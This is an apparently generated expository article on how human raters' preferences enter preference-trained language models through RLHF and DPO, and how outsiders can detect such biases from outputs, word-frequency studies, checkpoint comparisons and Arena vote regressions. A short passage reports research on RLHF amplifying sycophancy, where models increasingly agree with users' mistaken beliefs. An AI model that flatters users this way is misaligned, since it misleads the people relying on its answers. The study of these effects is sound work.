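# Detecting rater-induced biases in preference-trained models from their outputs

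## How raters' preferences enter a model, and what an outsider can see

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, drawing each piece according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next pieces. Companies that turn such a model into an assistant usually train it partly on human choices. People called raters, annotators or labelers read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the training makes similar answers more likely. The original form of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and "preference training" covers RLHF and its later variants.

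A rater may prefer an answer for its accuracy, but also for its length, politeness or confident tone. When many raters share such a preference, the model can learn it even if nobody intended it to. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that such biases easily enter the final model, and that some, such as flattery, come from human habits that developers often do not think to cover in their labelling criteria.

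An outside evaluator can query the model but has no access to its weights, its training data or the records of raters' choices. What the evaluator can infer about the raters from the model's answers depends on how the raters' choices affect those answers.

### From raw text to assistant

The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues the user's text when the user would want an answer. When Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush's name and then continues with loosely related facts and scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, replies in two sentences.

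The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce example answers. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to some 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The fine-tuned model then serves as the reference model, the starting point for preference training.

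The InstructGPT contractors next acted as judges, ranking four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The developer trains a reward model on these comparisons. This second network takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that raters would tend to choose.

In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels in this stage. Raters influence the language model here only through the reward model, which applies whatever it learned from their choices, wanted or unwanted, to every answer it scores. The developer also subtracts from each score a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities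 move away from those of the reference model. Without the penalty, the language model can drift into kinds of text that the reward model scores unreliably.

That was the standard recipe around the release of ChatGPT, but today's recipes have more stages. Tülu 3, which Lambert uses as a fully open example, was first fine-tuned on about a million examples, most of them machine-written. It then went through preference training on about a million pairs and a short run of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Other developers train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. A difference between a base model and a finished assistant may therefore come from any of several stages, not only preference training.

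### From choices to scores to a changed model

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If answers A and B to the same prompt have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(raters choose A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that raters choose A depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of zero means an even split, and a gap of 1 means that raters choose A about 73% of the time. Conversely, if raters choose A with probability p, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). Training adjusts the reward model's scores so that the formula gives high probability to the choices that raters made.

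The final stage then maximizes the average reward minus beta times the distance from the reference model. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between the trained model's probability for an answer and the reference model's, taken over the answers the trained model writes.) This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt,

trained probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward / beta) / Z

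where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Training in this ideal form reweights what the reference model could already write. A smaller beta means a weaker penalty and a stronger reweighting. The notation varies between papers: Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write beta for the inverse quantity, so that a larger beta in their formulas means stronger optimization.

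Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same place without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the formula above for the reward:

reward = beta × ln(trained probability / reference probability) + beta × ln Z

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Substituting this difference into Bradley–Terry leaves an expression that contains only probabilities from the two language models. The developer can therefore fit the language model directly to the raters' choices, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, without sampling new answers during training. A bias in the comparisons enters the model this way too, but DPO produces no separate reward model that an auditor could request.

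### A leaning of three percentage points

Suppose two answers are alike except that one ends with an offer of further help. If raters did not care about the offer, they would choose each answer half the time, but suppose they choose the one with the offer 53% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses this shift from 50% to 53% as a hypothetical example.

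The reward gap is ln(0.53 / 0.47), or about 0.12. With beta at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12 / 0.1) = exp(1.2), or about 3.3. If the reference model wrote the two versions equally often, the trained model writes the version with the offer 77% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other settings, assuming that the offer adds 0.12 to the reward of every answer containing it and is unrelated to anything else raters reward.

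| Beta | Factor on the odds | Share of answers with the offer, from 50% in the reference model | Share, from 10% in the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% | 55% |

If beta is 1 and the model starts out adding the offer half the time, after training it adds the offer exactly as often as raters chose it. With a lower beta, it adds the offer more often than raters chose it, so a preference too slight for any single rater to notice can become obvious to users.

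These figures describe an ideal optimum. In practice, developers fit reward models to a finite set of comparisons, stop the optimization before it converges, and sometimes add other objectives. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, also trained on pretraining text to limit losses on standard benchmarks. The factor of 3.3 therefore does not predict the size of the shift in a given product. There is better evidence for the direction of the shift. Shapira and colleagues generated N answers to each prompt with a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward, which favors high-reward answers as training does. As N rose, agreement with a user's mistaken belief became more common on prompts where the reward model scored it above correction, and rarer where correction scored higher.

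Their analysis also replaces the assumption behind the table with an exact condition. Ideal training makes a feature more common precisely when the feature is positively correlated with exp(reward / beta) among the reference model's answers. A feature can therefore spread even if raters are indifferent to it, because it accompanies something they like. For example, if the reference model tends to add offers of help to its most thorough answers and raters prefer thoroughness, training will make the offers more common too. A feature can also fail to spread even if raters prefer it in most pairs. If they mildly prefer the offer in most pairs but strongly reject it in a few, such as after a request for a short answer, answers with offers can score lower on average.

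### Why more labels do not remove a shared leaning

Raters often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such a complex task. Some of the raters' individual quirks may cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons.

More labels average out the chance imbalance from random rater errors, but they also let a reward model learn a consistent rater preference more precisely. A rater who misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button is as likely to err in favour of the closing offer as against it. Such errors pull all choice rates towards 50% and so shrink reward gaps, but they don't systematically favour either option. With 100 independent comparisons that differ only in the offer, the observed share of choices has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a true rate of 53% cannot be reliably distinguished from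 an even split. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a point, so 53% is six standard errors from an even split and the reward model can fit it closely.

Raters need not all share the leaning, either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the overall shift as the fraction of labels affected times the average shift in those labels, so a 15-point shift in 20% of labels produces the same 3-point overall shift. They suspect that strain from raters' working conditions is one source of such shifts, but nobody has tested this yet.

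Raters who share a vendor, a region or a set of habits also give less independent information than their number suggests. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a cluster. The standard correction for clustered samples divides 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, leaving the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. No one has measured the real correlation among raters, so the 48 only illustrates the problem. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to tell from chance, for the developer as much as for anyone else.

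Checking how often raters agree does not help detect a bias they share, because people with the same leaning agree more. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups in the training data. Most of what the reward models learned was therefore common to the raters, which could reflect either good judgment or a shared taste.

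### Raters as one cause among several

A rater-induced bias is a systematic tendency in a model that exists because raters favoured it beyond what the developer's instructions asked of them. For example, a model's tendency to end responses with offers of help is a rater-induced bias if the model would make fewer such offers had the same raters, under the same instructions, been indifferent to them. A bias in this sense may or may not be harmful.

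Several other causes can leave the same trace in a model's answers. The pretraining text may contain many customer-service exchanges that end with an offer of help, in which case the base model will already write them. The example answers may also end that way. For InstructGPT, the effect of the examples is hard to separate from that of the ratings, because the same contractors wrote the examples and judged the outputs. Their habits could have entered the model through either route, but only those that entered through the ratings are rater-induced biases. The examples for Tülu 3 came largely from other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, so a habit learned from them may originate with another company's raters.

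The developer may have asked for the behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room. They had raters prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Raters who reward an eager tone under such instructions are doing what they were asked to do. Lambert considers it an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values, and he sees few tools for checking. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave, but outsiders do not know how those intentions translate into data collection.

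Preference judgments may also come from an AI. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a language model compares two answers using a written principle, and its choices replace those of human raters. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from AI judges has low noise and high bias. If that is right, a strong and uniform tendency in a recent model is at least as likely to come from an AI judge as from people. Many developers mix human and AI preference data without publishing the proportions.

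Finally, the cause may lie outside training. A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, often hidden from the user, and a single line in it can make a model end every answer with an offer of help.

### Detection, location, attribution

Any suspected case therefore breaks up into three questions, and the evidence for one seldom settles the next.

To detect the bias, the evaluator has to show that the model offers help more often than some standard would predict, and has to defend the choice of standard. It could be human answers to the same questions, another model's answers, or the raters' written instructions if they are public.

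Locating a bias means determining whether preference training produced it. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after that stage, on the same prompts. If the reference model already ends 77% of its answers with an offer and the trained model does too, the cause lies in an earlier stage of training.

Attribution means establishing whether the raters caused the bias. Even a jump from 50% to 77% during preference training could instead come from the instructions, an AI judge, or a chance link between the offer and some other rewarded feature. Ruling these out requires knowing who compared the answers, what the developer told them, and which answers they chose when the offer was the only difference.

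### What an evaluator may have to work with

How far anyone gets with these questions depends on their access. The levels of access range from what every user has to what few people can consult, even inside a company. The order is rough, since a developer may publish its comparisons but keep its earlier models private.

1. Text outputs. The evaluator sends prompts, reads answers and counts. Rates come from repeated sampling, so small differences take many queries.
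2. Token probabilities. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model handles, and some services report the probability of each. Where a service also does this for text that the evaluator supplies, one can compare the probability of an answer with and without the closing offer directly, even if the model would rarely write either.
3. Earlier checkpoints, meaning saved copies of the base model and the reference model. With token probabilities from both sides of preference training, the evaluator can compute the ratio of trained to reference probability, the quantity in the DPO formula. Under ideal training, beta times the logarithm of that ratio is the reward, up to an amount that is the same for every answer to a given prompt; that unknown amount is one reason why outputs do not determine the reward.
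4. The reward model. The evaluator can score any pair of answers, including pairs that differ in one feature only, and no longer has to guess at the effects of beta or of unfinished optimization.
5. The comparisons: prompts, pairs of answers and the choice in each. Here one can count how often the answer with the offer won, with no model in between.
6. The comparisons with rater identities. These show whether a leaning belongs to nearly everyone or to a few prolific raters, and whether one person's choices changed over time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that preference datasets often carry timestamps but carry rater identities only unreliably, and that they usually lack any record of workload, breaks or what a rater had read earlier in the day.

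## Overused words: comparing a model before and after preference training

Between 2020 and the spring of 2024, the frequency of "delves" in the abstracts on PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, rose from about 0.2 to 14 per million words. "Intricate" rose from 6 to 44 per million, and "underscores" from 4.5 to 45. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, linked such words to ChatGPT. They first listed 50 words that had become more common for no obvious reason, which ruled out words like "omicron". Then they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals, including "delves", which ChatGPT used 183 times per million words.

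The surge also appeared outside medical journals. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts, which found that the use of "delve" and "meticulous" rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release.

Comparison with human abstracts shows that ChatGPT overuses these words, but the cause is harder to establish. In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that cheap, outsourced labour in Africa was shaping the English of AI systems. As Juzek and Ward summarize the idea, words like "delve" may be more common in the varieties of English that raters speak, such as Nigerian English, and raters would then have passed this vocabulary on to the model.

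### What the first paper could not confirm

Juzek and Ward searched the International Corpus of English, which collects samples of national varieties, for the 21 words and found no variety in which they were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture. Most of the national samples contain about a million words, and "delves" occurs about 0.5 times per million words on Wikipedia. At that rate, a sample would probably contain the word once or not at all, and a sample from a variety that used it three times as often could easily contain the same number.

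They also checked whether ChatGPT might be repeating its training text. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what that text was, so they used scientific preprints, news and Wikipedia, which were probably part of it. The 21 words were generally much less common in these sources than in ChatGPT's abstracts.

They also tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, comparing its Base version with its Chat version, which had gone through fine-tuning and RLHF. For each version they computed the per-word entropy of human abstracts and of ChatGPT's rewrites, where a lower value means that the text is more predictable to the model. In Base, the values were almost equal, at 1.616 for the human abstracts and 1.633 for the rewrites. In Chat, the rewrites were clearly more predictable, at 0.886 against 1.051 for the human abstracts. Some part of the later training had moved Llama towards the kind of text that ChatGPT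 writes. But the measure reflects everything about that text, including its sentence structure, and the gap was much smaller in the Chat version of Llama 3, at 1.174 for the human abstracts and 1.165 for the rewrites.

Finally, they recruited 201 participants in India and showed them pairs of abstracts, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. After exclusions, 607 ratings remained. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, the preference for the other abstract was significant. Juzek and Ward suspected that some participants had already learned to associate "delve" with AI. They also blamed their own materials, because they had ChatGPT insert the words into abstracts where they did not always fit.

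### Two Llama models finish the same abstracts

The follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), replaced the fixed word list with one derived by comparing Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, the same small model before and after Meta turned it into an assistant. Meta used DPO for Llama 3's preference training. The procedure had five steps.

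1. They drew 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020, before AI writing tools were in wide use, and dropped those with fewer than 40 words. This left 9,853.
2. They cut each abstract in half and prompted both models to continue from the first half.
3. They used another model, GPT-4o, to strip out repetitive loops and remarks such as "Certainly, here is ...". This left 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct.
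4. A tagging program reduced each word to its dictionary form and labelled its part of speech, so that "delve" and "delves" count together and "run" the noun counts apart from "run" the verb.
5. They computed how often each word occurred per million words in either collection, and used a chi-square test to pick out differences too large to put down to chance.

Both models start from the same half-abstracts, so they begin with the same subject matter. They also share their pretraining, which removes the main worry about comparing a model with human text, that even a base model does not write like a person. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), the base version of OLMo-1B, a small open model, differed from the human baseline on 18 of 24 stylistic features, and its Instruct version on 22. Comparing the Instruct version only with human text would have made most of those 22 differences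 look like effects of the later training.

The test found 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base. The table shows a few from near the top of the list.

| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
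| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |
| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 | 1,663% |

"Radar" is a false hit. Several of the sampled abstracts concern radar, and Instruct's continuations stayed on that subject while Base's drifted to others. "Theanine", an amino acid found in tea, probably reached the list the same way. The chi-square test can't filter out such cases because it treats every occurrence as independent, even though one text about radar may use the word ten times. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) later used stricter rules, counting each continuation at most once for a given word and excluding words that appear in fewer than 20 of the model's continuations.

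The percentages also look more precise than they are. Most words at the top of the list have the same Base frequency as "nuanced", 0.6 per million, which is one or two occurrences in a collection of this size. One more chance occurrence in Base would cut the increase by a third or a half. Instruct certainly uses "nuanced" far more than Base, but "85 times as often" is a rough figure.

The method still works well as a screening tool. Juzek and Ward also compared Instruct's continuations with the real second halves of the abstracts, and 813 of the 814 words were overused in that comparison too. The new list included 28 of 32 words that earlier papers had named as typical of AI writing. Screening needs only text from the two models, so anyone can do it when a developer has published both. Closed models such as ChatGPT have no public base version, so outsiders have to compare their output with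 human writing instead.

### Re-enacting the rating task

The list shows what changed between Base and Instruct. To connect the change with raters, Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer text that contains the listed words.

The researchers had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords, then looked for versions that happened to contain many or few of the listed words. This avoided the mistake of forcing words into abstracts. Each word's score was its percentage increase divided by 1,000, and each version's score was the sum of its words' scores. The researchers discarded versions outside 90 to 110 words and, because "delve" had acquired a bad reputation, every version containing one of the 21 most notorious words. They chose 30 pairs from the rest, with matched lengths and large score differences. The higher-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the lower-scoring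 ones 1.7.

The raters were 400 people recruited online from countries of the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, 90% of them from Africa. Each saw 20 of the pairs and picked the version they preferred overall. The researchers excluded 46.8% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks and some for responding too fast to have read the text. That left 4,039 ratings, about 135 per pair. Participants chose the word-rich version 52.4% of the time, a statistically significant difference from an even split (chi-square test, p < 0.01).

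That test again assumes independent observations, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and everyone rated from the same 30. Juzek and Ward therefore added a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. It gave the same average, 0.524, with a z-value of 33.2, which they report as highly significant. But this z-value measures the distance from zero, and the question is whether the share differs from 0.5. It implies a standard error of about 0.016, so 0.524 is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which is not significant by the usual standard. The preference may well be real, but the evidence that it extends beyond these pairs and these people is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

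The pairs containing "nuanced" fit poorly with the hypothesis that raters like the listed words. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points to a version's score, more than the average word-rich version's total, so these pairs had by far the largest score differences. If the hypothesis were right, they should also have shown the strongest preference. But participants chose the version with "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the word-rich version in the other pairs.

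Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and judging from the three percentages, only about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word, so the result may be a fluke. They guess that participants recognized "nuanced" as a typical AI word, as happened with "delve" in the earlier study. If so, adding participants would not fix the experiment, because nobody can now recruit raters who have not been exposed to years of AI prose. The people who rated answers for Meta did so before these words became notorious, or at least when fewer people knew of their reputation. If the guess is wrong, participants disliked the word itself, even though it was the one that had increased the most.

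The 2025 test did not include "delve". The only rating data on the word in the two papers come from the Indian study, where the preference was in the opposite direction.

### A small preference and a large rise

The formula for ideal preference training gives a rough estimate of whether a preference of 52.4% could produce increases like those in the table. With beta at 0.1, that preference multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 2.6, but "nuanced" rose about 85-fold. A rise that large at the same beta would require raters to choose the answer with "nuanced" about 61% of the time. With a preference of 52.4%, beta would have to be about 0.02.

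This is an illustration and can't refute the hypothesis, because the two numbers measure different things. The 52.4% is a preference between whole abstracts that differ in several listed words at once, so it can't be attributed to any single word. The 85 is the largest of 814 frequency ratios, and its denominator depends on one or two occurrences, so chance has probably inflated it.

The calculation still suggests that a slight preference could double or triple a word's frequency, which may explain the whole increase for many of the 814 words. For the words at the top of the list, something else probably contributed. The preference for "nuanced" was 46.6%, which by the same formula would cut the word's odds to about a quarter rather than raise them.

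The most obvious candidate is supervised fine-tuning. Llama Instruct has been through all of Meta's later training, and DPO is only one part of that. Juzek and Ward acknowledge this but argue that none of the other differences from Llama Base is known to cause overuse of words, which leaves preference training as the most plausible source. That was reasonable when few developers released models from the intermediate stages, and papers from 2026 cite the conclusion with some confidence. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), for example, gives preference tuning as the most likely origin of "delve". But comparing Base with Instruct cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. Developers have since released models that allow the two stages to be compared directly.

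### Models with a published checkpoint for each stage

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo and Tülu models as a series of checkpoints. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), OLMo 2 went through the same sequence of stages as Tülu 3. An outsider can run the same prompts through every checkpoint and see at which one a habit appears. Two studies from 2026 do this for habits of wording, though neither repeats the count of "delve" and related words in scientific prose.

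In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word replies to prompts such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word". When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. He then gave the same prompts to the checkpoints of OLMo and Tülu. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) counted uses of the Mandarin construction "bushi X, ershi Y" ("not X, but Y"). Chinese readers complain about it in chatbot prose, much as English readers complain about its English counterpart. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human texts. The table shows the open models' results at each training stage.

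| Habit and model | Change at supervised fine-tuning | Change at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| "Serendipity" in reply to "Pick a word", OLMo 3.1 32B (Parikh) | from 0% to 14% | from 14% to 7% |
| Replies that match the most common answer of the 105 models, OLMo 3.1 32B (Parikh) | from 23% to 54% | from 54% to 58% |
| Replies that match the most common answer, Tülu 3 8B (Parikh) | from 5% to 22% | from 22% to 19% |
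| "Not X, but Y" per 10,000 characters, Tülu 3 (Peng and colleagues) | up 0.02 | up 0.15 |
| "Not X, but Y" per 10,000 characters, OLMo 2 (Peng and colleagues) | up 0.08 | up 0.12 |

The "serendipity" row shows how comparing only two endpoints can mislead. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the word 0% of the time as a base model and 2% of the time after the last stage of reinforcement learning. Someone who had only those two models might well credit the rise to preference training, which in fact halved the rate. The example depends on a single model, because the smaller OLMo 3 and Tülu models did not give the word at any stage.

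Part of the large change at supervised fine-tuning is an artefact, because base models often fail to answer the question. Parikh checked this without generating replies, by comparing the probabilities that each checkpoint assigned to a few common answers. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B already ranked the most popular answer first in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning left that share unchanged while concentrating more probability on the favourite. Much of the preference for popular answers therefore existed before any rating took place. The same caution applies to Llama Base, which was also given an instruction ("Continue the following academic article") that it had never been trained to follow.

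In Mandarin, the larger increase comes at DPO, as the rater hypothesis would predict. But the rates are very low. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints that Peng and colleagues tested used the construction less than half as often per 10,000 Chinese characters as the commercial model with the lowest rate, and less often than the human texts. When they excluded answers cut off by the length limit, OLMo 2's rate fell at supervised fine-tuning instead of rising. OLMo 2 is also poorly suited to a Mandarin test because its developers did not train it for multilingual use.

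Unlike Llama's, the comparisons used in these models' preference training are public. Peng and colleagues examined 648,868 pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The construction appeared in 86 chosen answers and 75 rejected ones in the Tülu 3 data, and in 253 and 200 in the OLMo 2 data. These counts don't isolate a preference for the construction, because chosen and rejected answers also differ in length and in how much Chinese they contain, and a longer Chinese answer has more room for any Chinese phrase. After adjustment for both, the odds ratios were 0.95 and 1.04, where 1 means no preference, with margins of error wide enough to allow a moderate preference either way. The construction may have spread during DPO because it occurred alongside other features that made answers more likely to be chosen.

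A solid preference in such data would not have to come from people either, since AI judges can share it. Peng and colleagues showed two AI judges pairs of answers, an original with the construction and a version that kept only the "Y". Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured the original even where nothing in the context called for a correction, with a mean score of 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is a tie. GPT-6.1 Sol leaned the same way, but its mean score was only 0.52.

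Even a clear rise in a word's use at one training stage doesn't show that the habit started there. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of datasets, the reward scored training outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without them. The habit then spread to responses without the personality, and model-written answers containing the words ended up in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. To an outsider with checkpoints of GPT-5.5, the habit could have appeared to start with fine-tuning, one model generation after the reward that caused it. The source was also a developer's reward for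 a playful style, unrelated to anyone's dialect. OpenAI could establish the cause because it had the reward scores and the training data.

### The same favourites in other languages

Other languages offer an indirect test of whether the overuse comes from tuning. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* argues that if it does, and the tuning data are mostly English, then the words a model overuses in other languages should be translations or formal near-equivalents of the words it overuses in English.

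The overused words are, to a fair extent, similar across languages. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each of 34 languages and compared its continuations with the real ones. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 of the short passages compared, while the journalists used it in 16. Verbs meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" were among them in 20.

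That fits the rater hypothesis, but it fits others just as well. Juzek notes that the pretraining text is mostly English and that the model represents different languages in a shared space of meanings, so an English habit from any stage of training could carry over. He had only the finished model, so he could not compare stages. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking of overused English words correlated at 0.85 with that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but at only 0.46 with that of Google's Gemini. If raters everywhere liked the same words, the rankings would probably agree more closely. Different rater pools, fine-tuning examples or AI judges could each explain the gap.

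### Age, region, dialect or haste

Suppose that raters do prefer these words slightly. Four explanations are on the table, and Juzek and Ward leave the choice among them open.

Raters tend to be young, and nearly all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The models may have learned the word preferences of a younger generation and sped up a change that would have happened anyway. The 2025 participants were 30 years old on average, which matches the supposed rater pool, but the published analysis does not compare younger participants with older ones.

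The experiment also cannot show that the preference is regional. Recruiting in Africa and Southeast Asia made it more realistic, but it had no comparison group from, say, Britain or the United States, and readers there might also choose the word-rich version 52.4% of the time. The dialect explanation is narrower, since it requires the words to be more common in the raters' own English. The only evidence on that is the corpus search, which was too small to find much.

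The last possibility is that the task itself creates the preference. Someone judging unfamiliar text quickly may take a word like "underscore" as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward find this plausible because many raters work under time pressure for low pay, conditions they could not ethically reproduce. Their participants earned about $15 an hour. They also excluded people who read too fast or missed the attention checks, which made such an effect harder to detect because these participants most resembled hurried raters. If haste is the cause, the preference should be stronger among the 187 people they excluded.

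A follow-up could separate these explanations by giving the same pairs to groups that differ in one respect, such as region or time allowed. It would need roughly 6,800 usable ratings from each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a group that prefers the word-rich version 52.4% of the time from one that is indifferent. It would need more if each person rated many pairs. The 2025 study had 4,039 usable ratings in total.

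## Length, lists and jargon: changing one feature at a time

Length was one of the first biases that researchers suspected in preference training. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied how length correlates with reward in RLHF, and later papers cite it for the finding that reward models often favour long answers even when the extra words add nothing. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models and still found a length bias.

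Ordinary users' votes show a similar pattern. On Chatbot Arena, a website since renamed LMArena, visitors ask two models the same question and vote for the better answer. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 49,865 of these comparisons. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers.

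These figures do not show that voters like length or lists, because a longer answer may explain a step the shorter one omits, and a better model may both write more and make fewer mistakes. Testing whether length itself wins votes requires comparing answers that differ only in length. A regression does this statistically by estimating the effects of length and other causes together. The experimental method is to create a counterfactual pair by rewriting an answer so that, as far as possible, only one feature changes.

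### A regression on invented votes

To adjust for length, one can use the Bradley–Terry formula with a strength s for each model in place of a reward, and add a term for the difference in length:

P(X's answer beats Y's) = σ(s(X) − s(Y) + γz)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns a gap into a probability, and z measures how much longer X's answer is. The regression estimates γ, the effect of length, and the models' strengths together. If γ is zero, length makes no difference after adjusting for the models' strengths.

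Suppose we compare answers from models X and Y 1,000 times. To simplify the arithmetic, let z be 1 when X's answer is longer and −1 when Y's is. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Comparisons | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's answer is longer | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| Y's answer is longer | 200 | 120 | 80 |

The longer answer wins 680 times out of 1,000, which looks like a strong taste for length. But X wins 60% of the time even when its answer is the shorter one, so part of its success must have another cause. The regression fits the odds in both rows:

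s(X) − s(Y) + γ = ln(600 / 200) = 1.10

s(X) − s(Y) − γ = ln(120 / 80) = 0.41

The solution is a strength gap of 0.75 and a γ of 0.35. Between equally strong models, the longer answer would therefore win 59% of the time, well below the raw 68%. X won 72% of the votes, but the formula predicts it would win only 68% if the answers were equally long.

The adjustment is accurate only if the formula is, and the formula gives each model one strength for all questions. If X's answers are longer on exactly those questions where they contain more substance, γ will include the value of that extra substance.

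### How the Arena's rankings moved

*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the Arena, applies this regression to the site's votes. It uses four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so an extra 20 tokens count much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

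Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and that for bold text to 0.056. Most of the apparent preference for lists may therefore have been a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

The table shows how the adjustment changed the overall ranks of five models in August 2024.

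| Model | Unadjusted | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After the adjustment, three models that had shared sixth place ended up 14 ranks apart. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to an answer's emoji count and emotional tone.

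LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and warns that adjusting for style could take away credit a model has earned. For example, a model that writes out its reasoning step by step may produce answers that are both longer and more often correct. The votes also come from website visitors, who may not resemble the people who rate answers for a developer. The regression can show that style sways readers, but not whether a particular model's style came from its raters.

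### Taking out the bold text

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they collected answers containing a given feature and removed only that feature. Using 200 pairs of original and edited answers per feature, they recorded how often each of seven models preferred the version with the feature. They treated a rate of 50% as unbiased.

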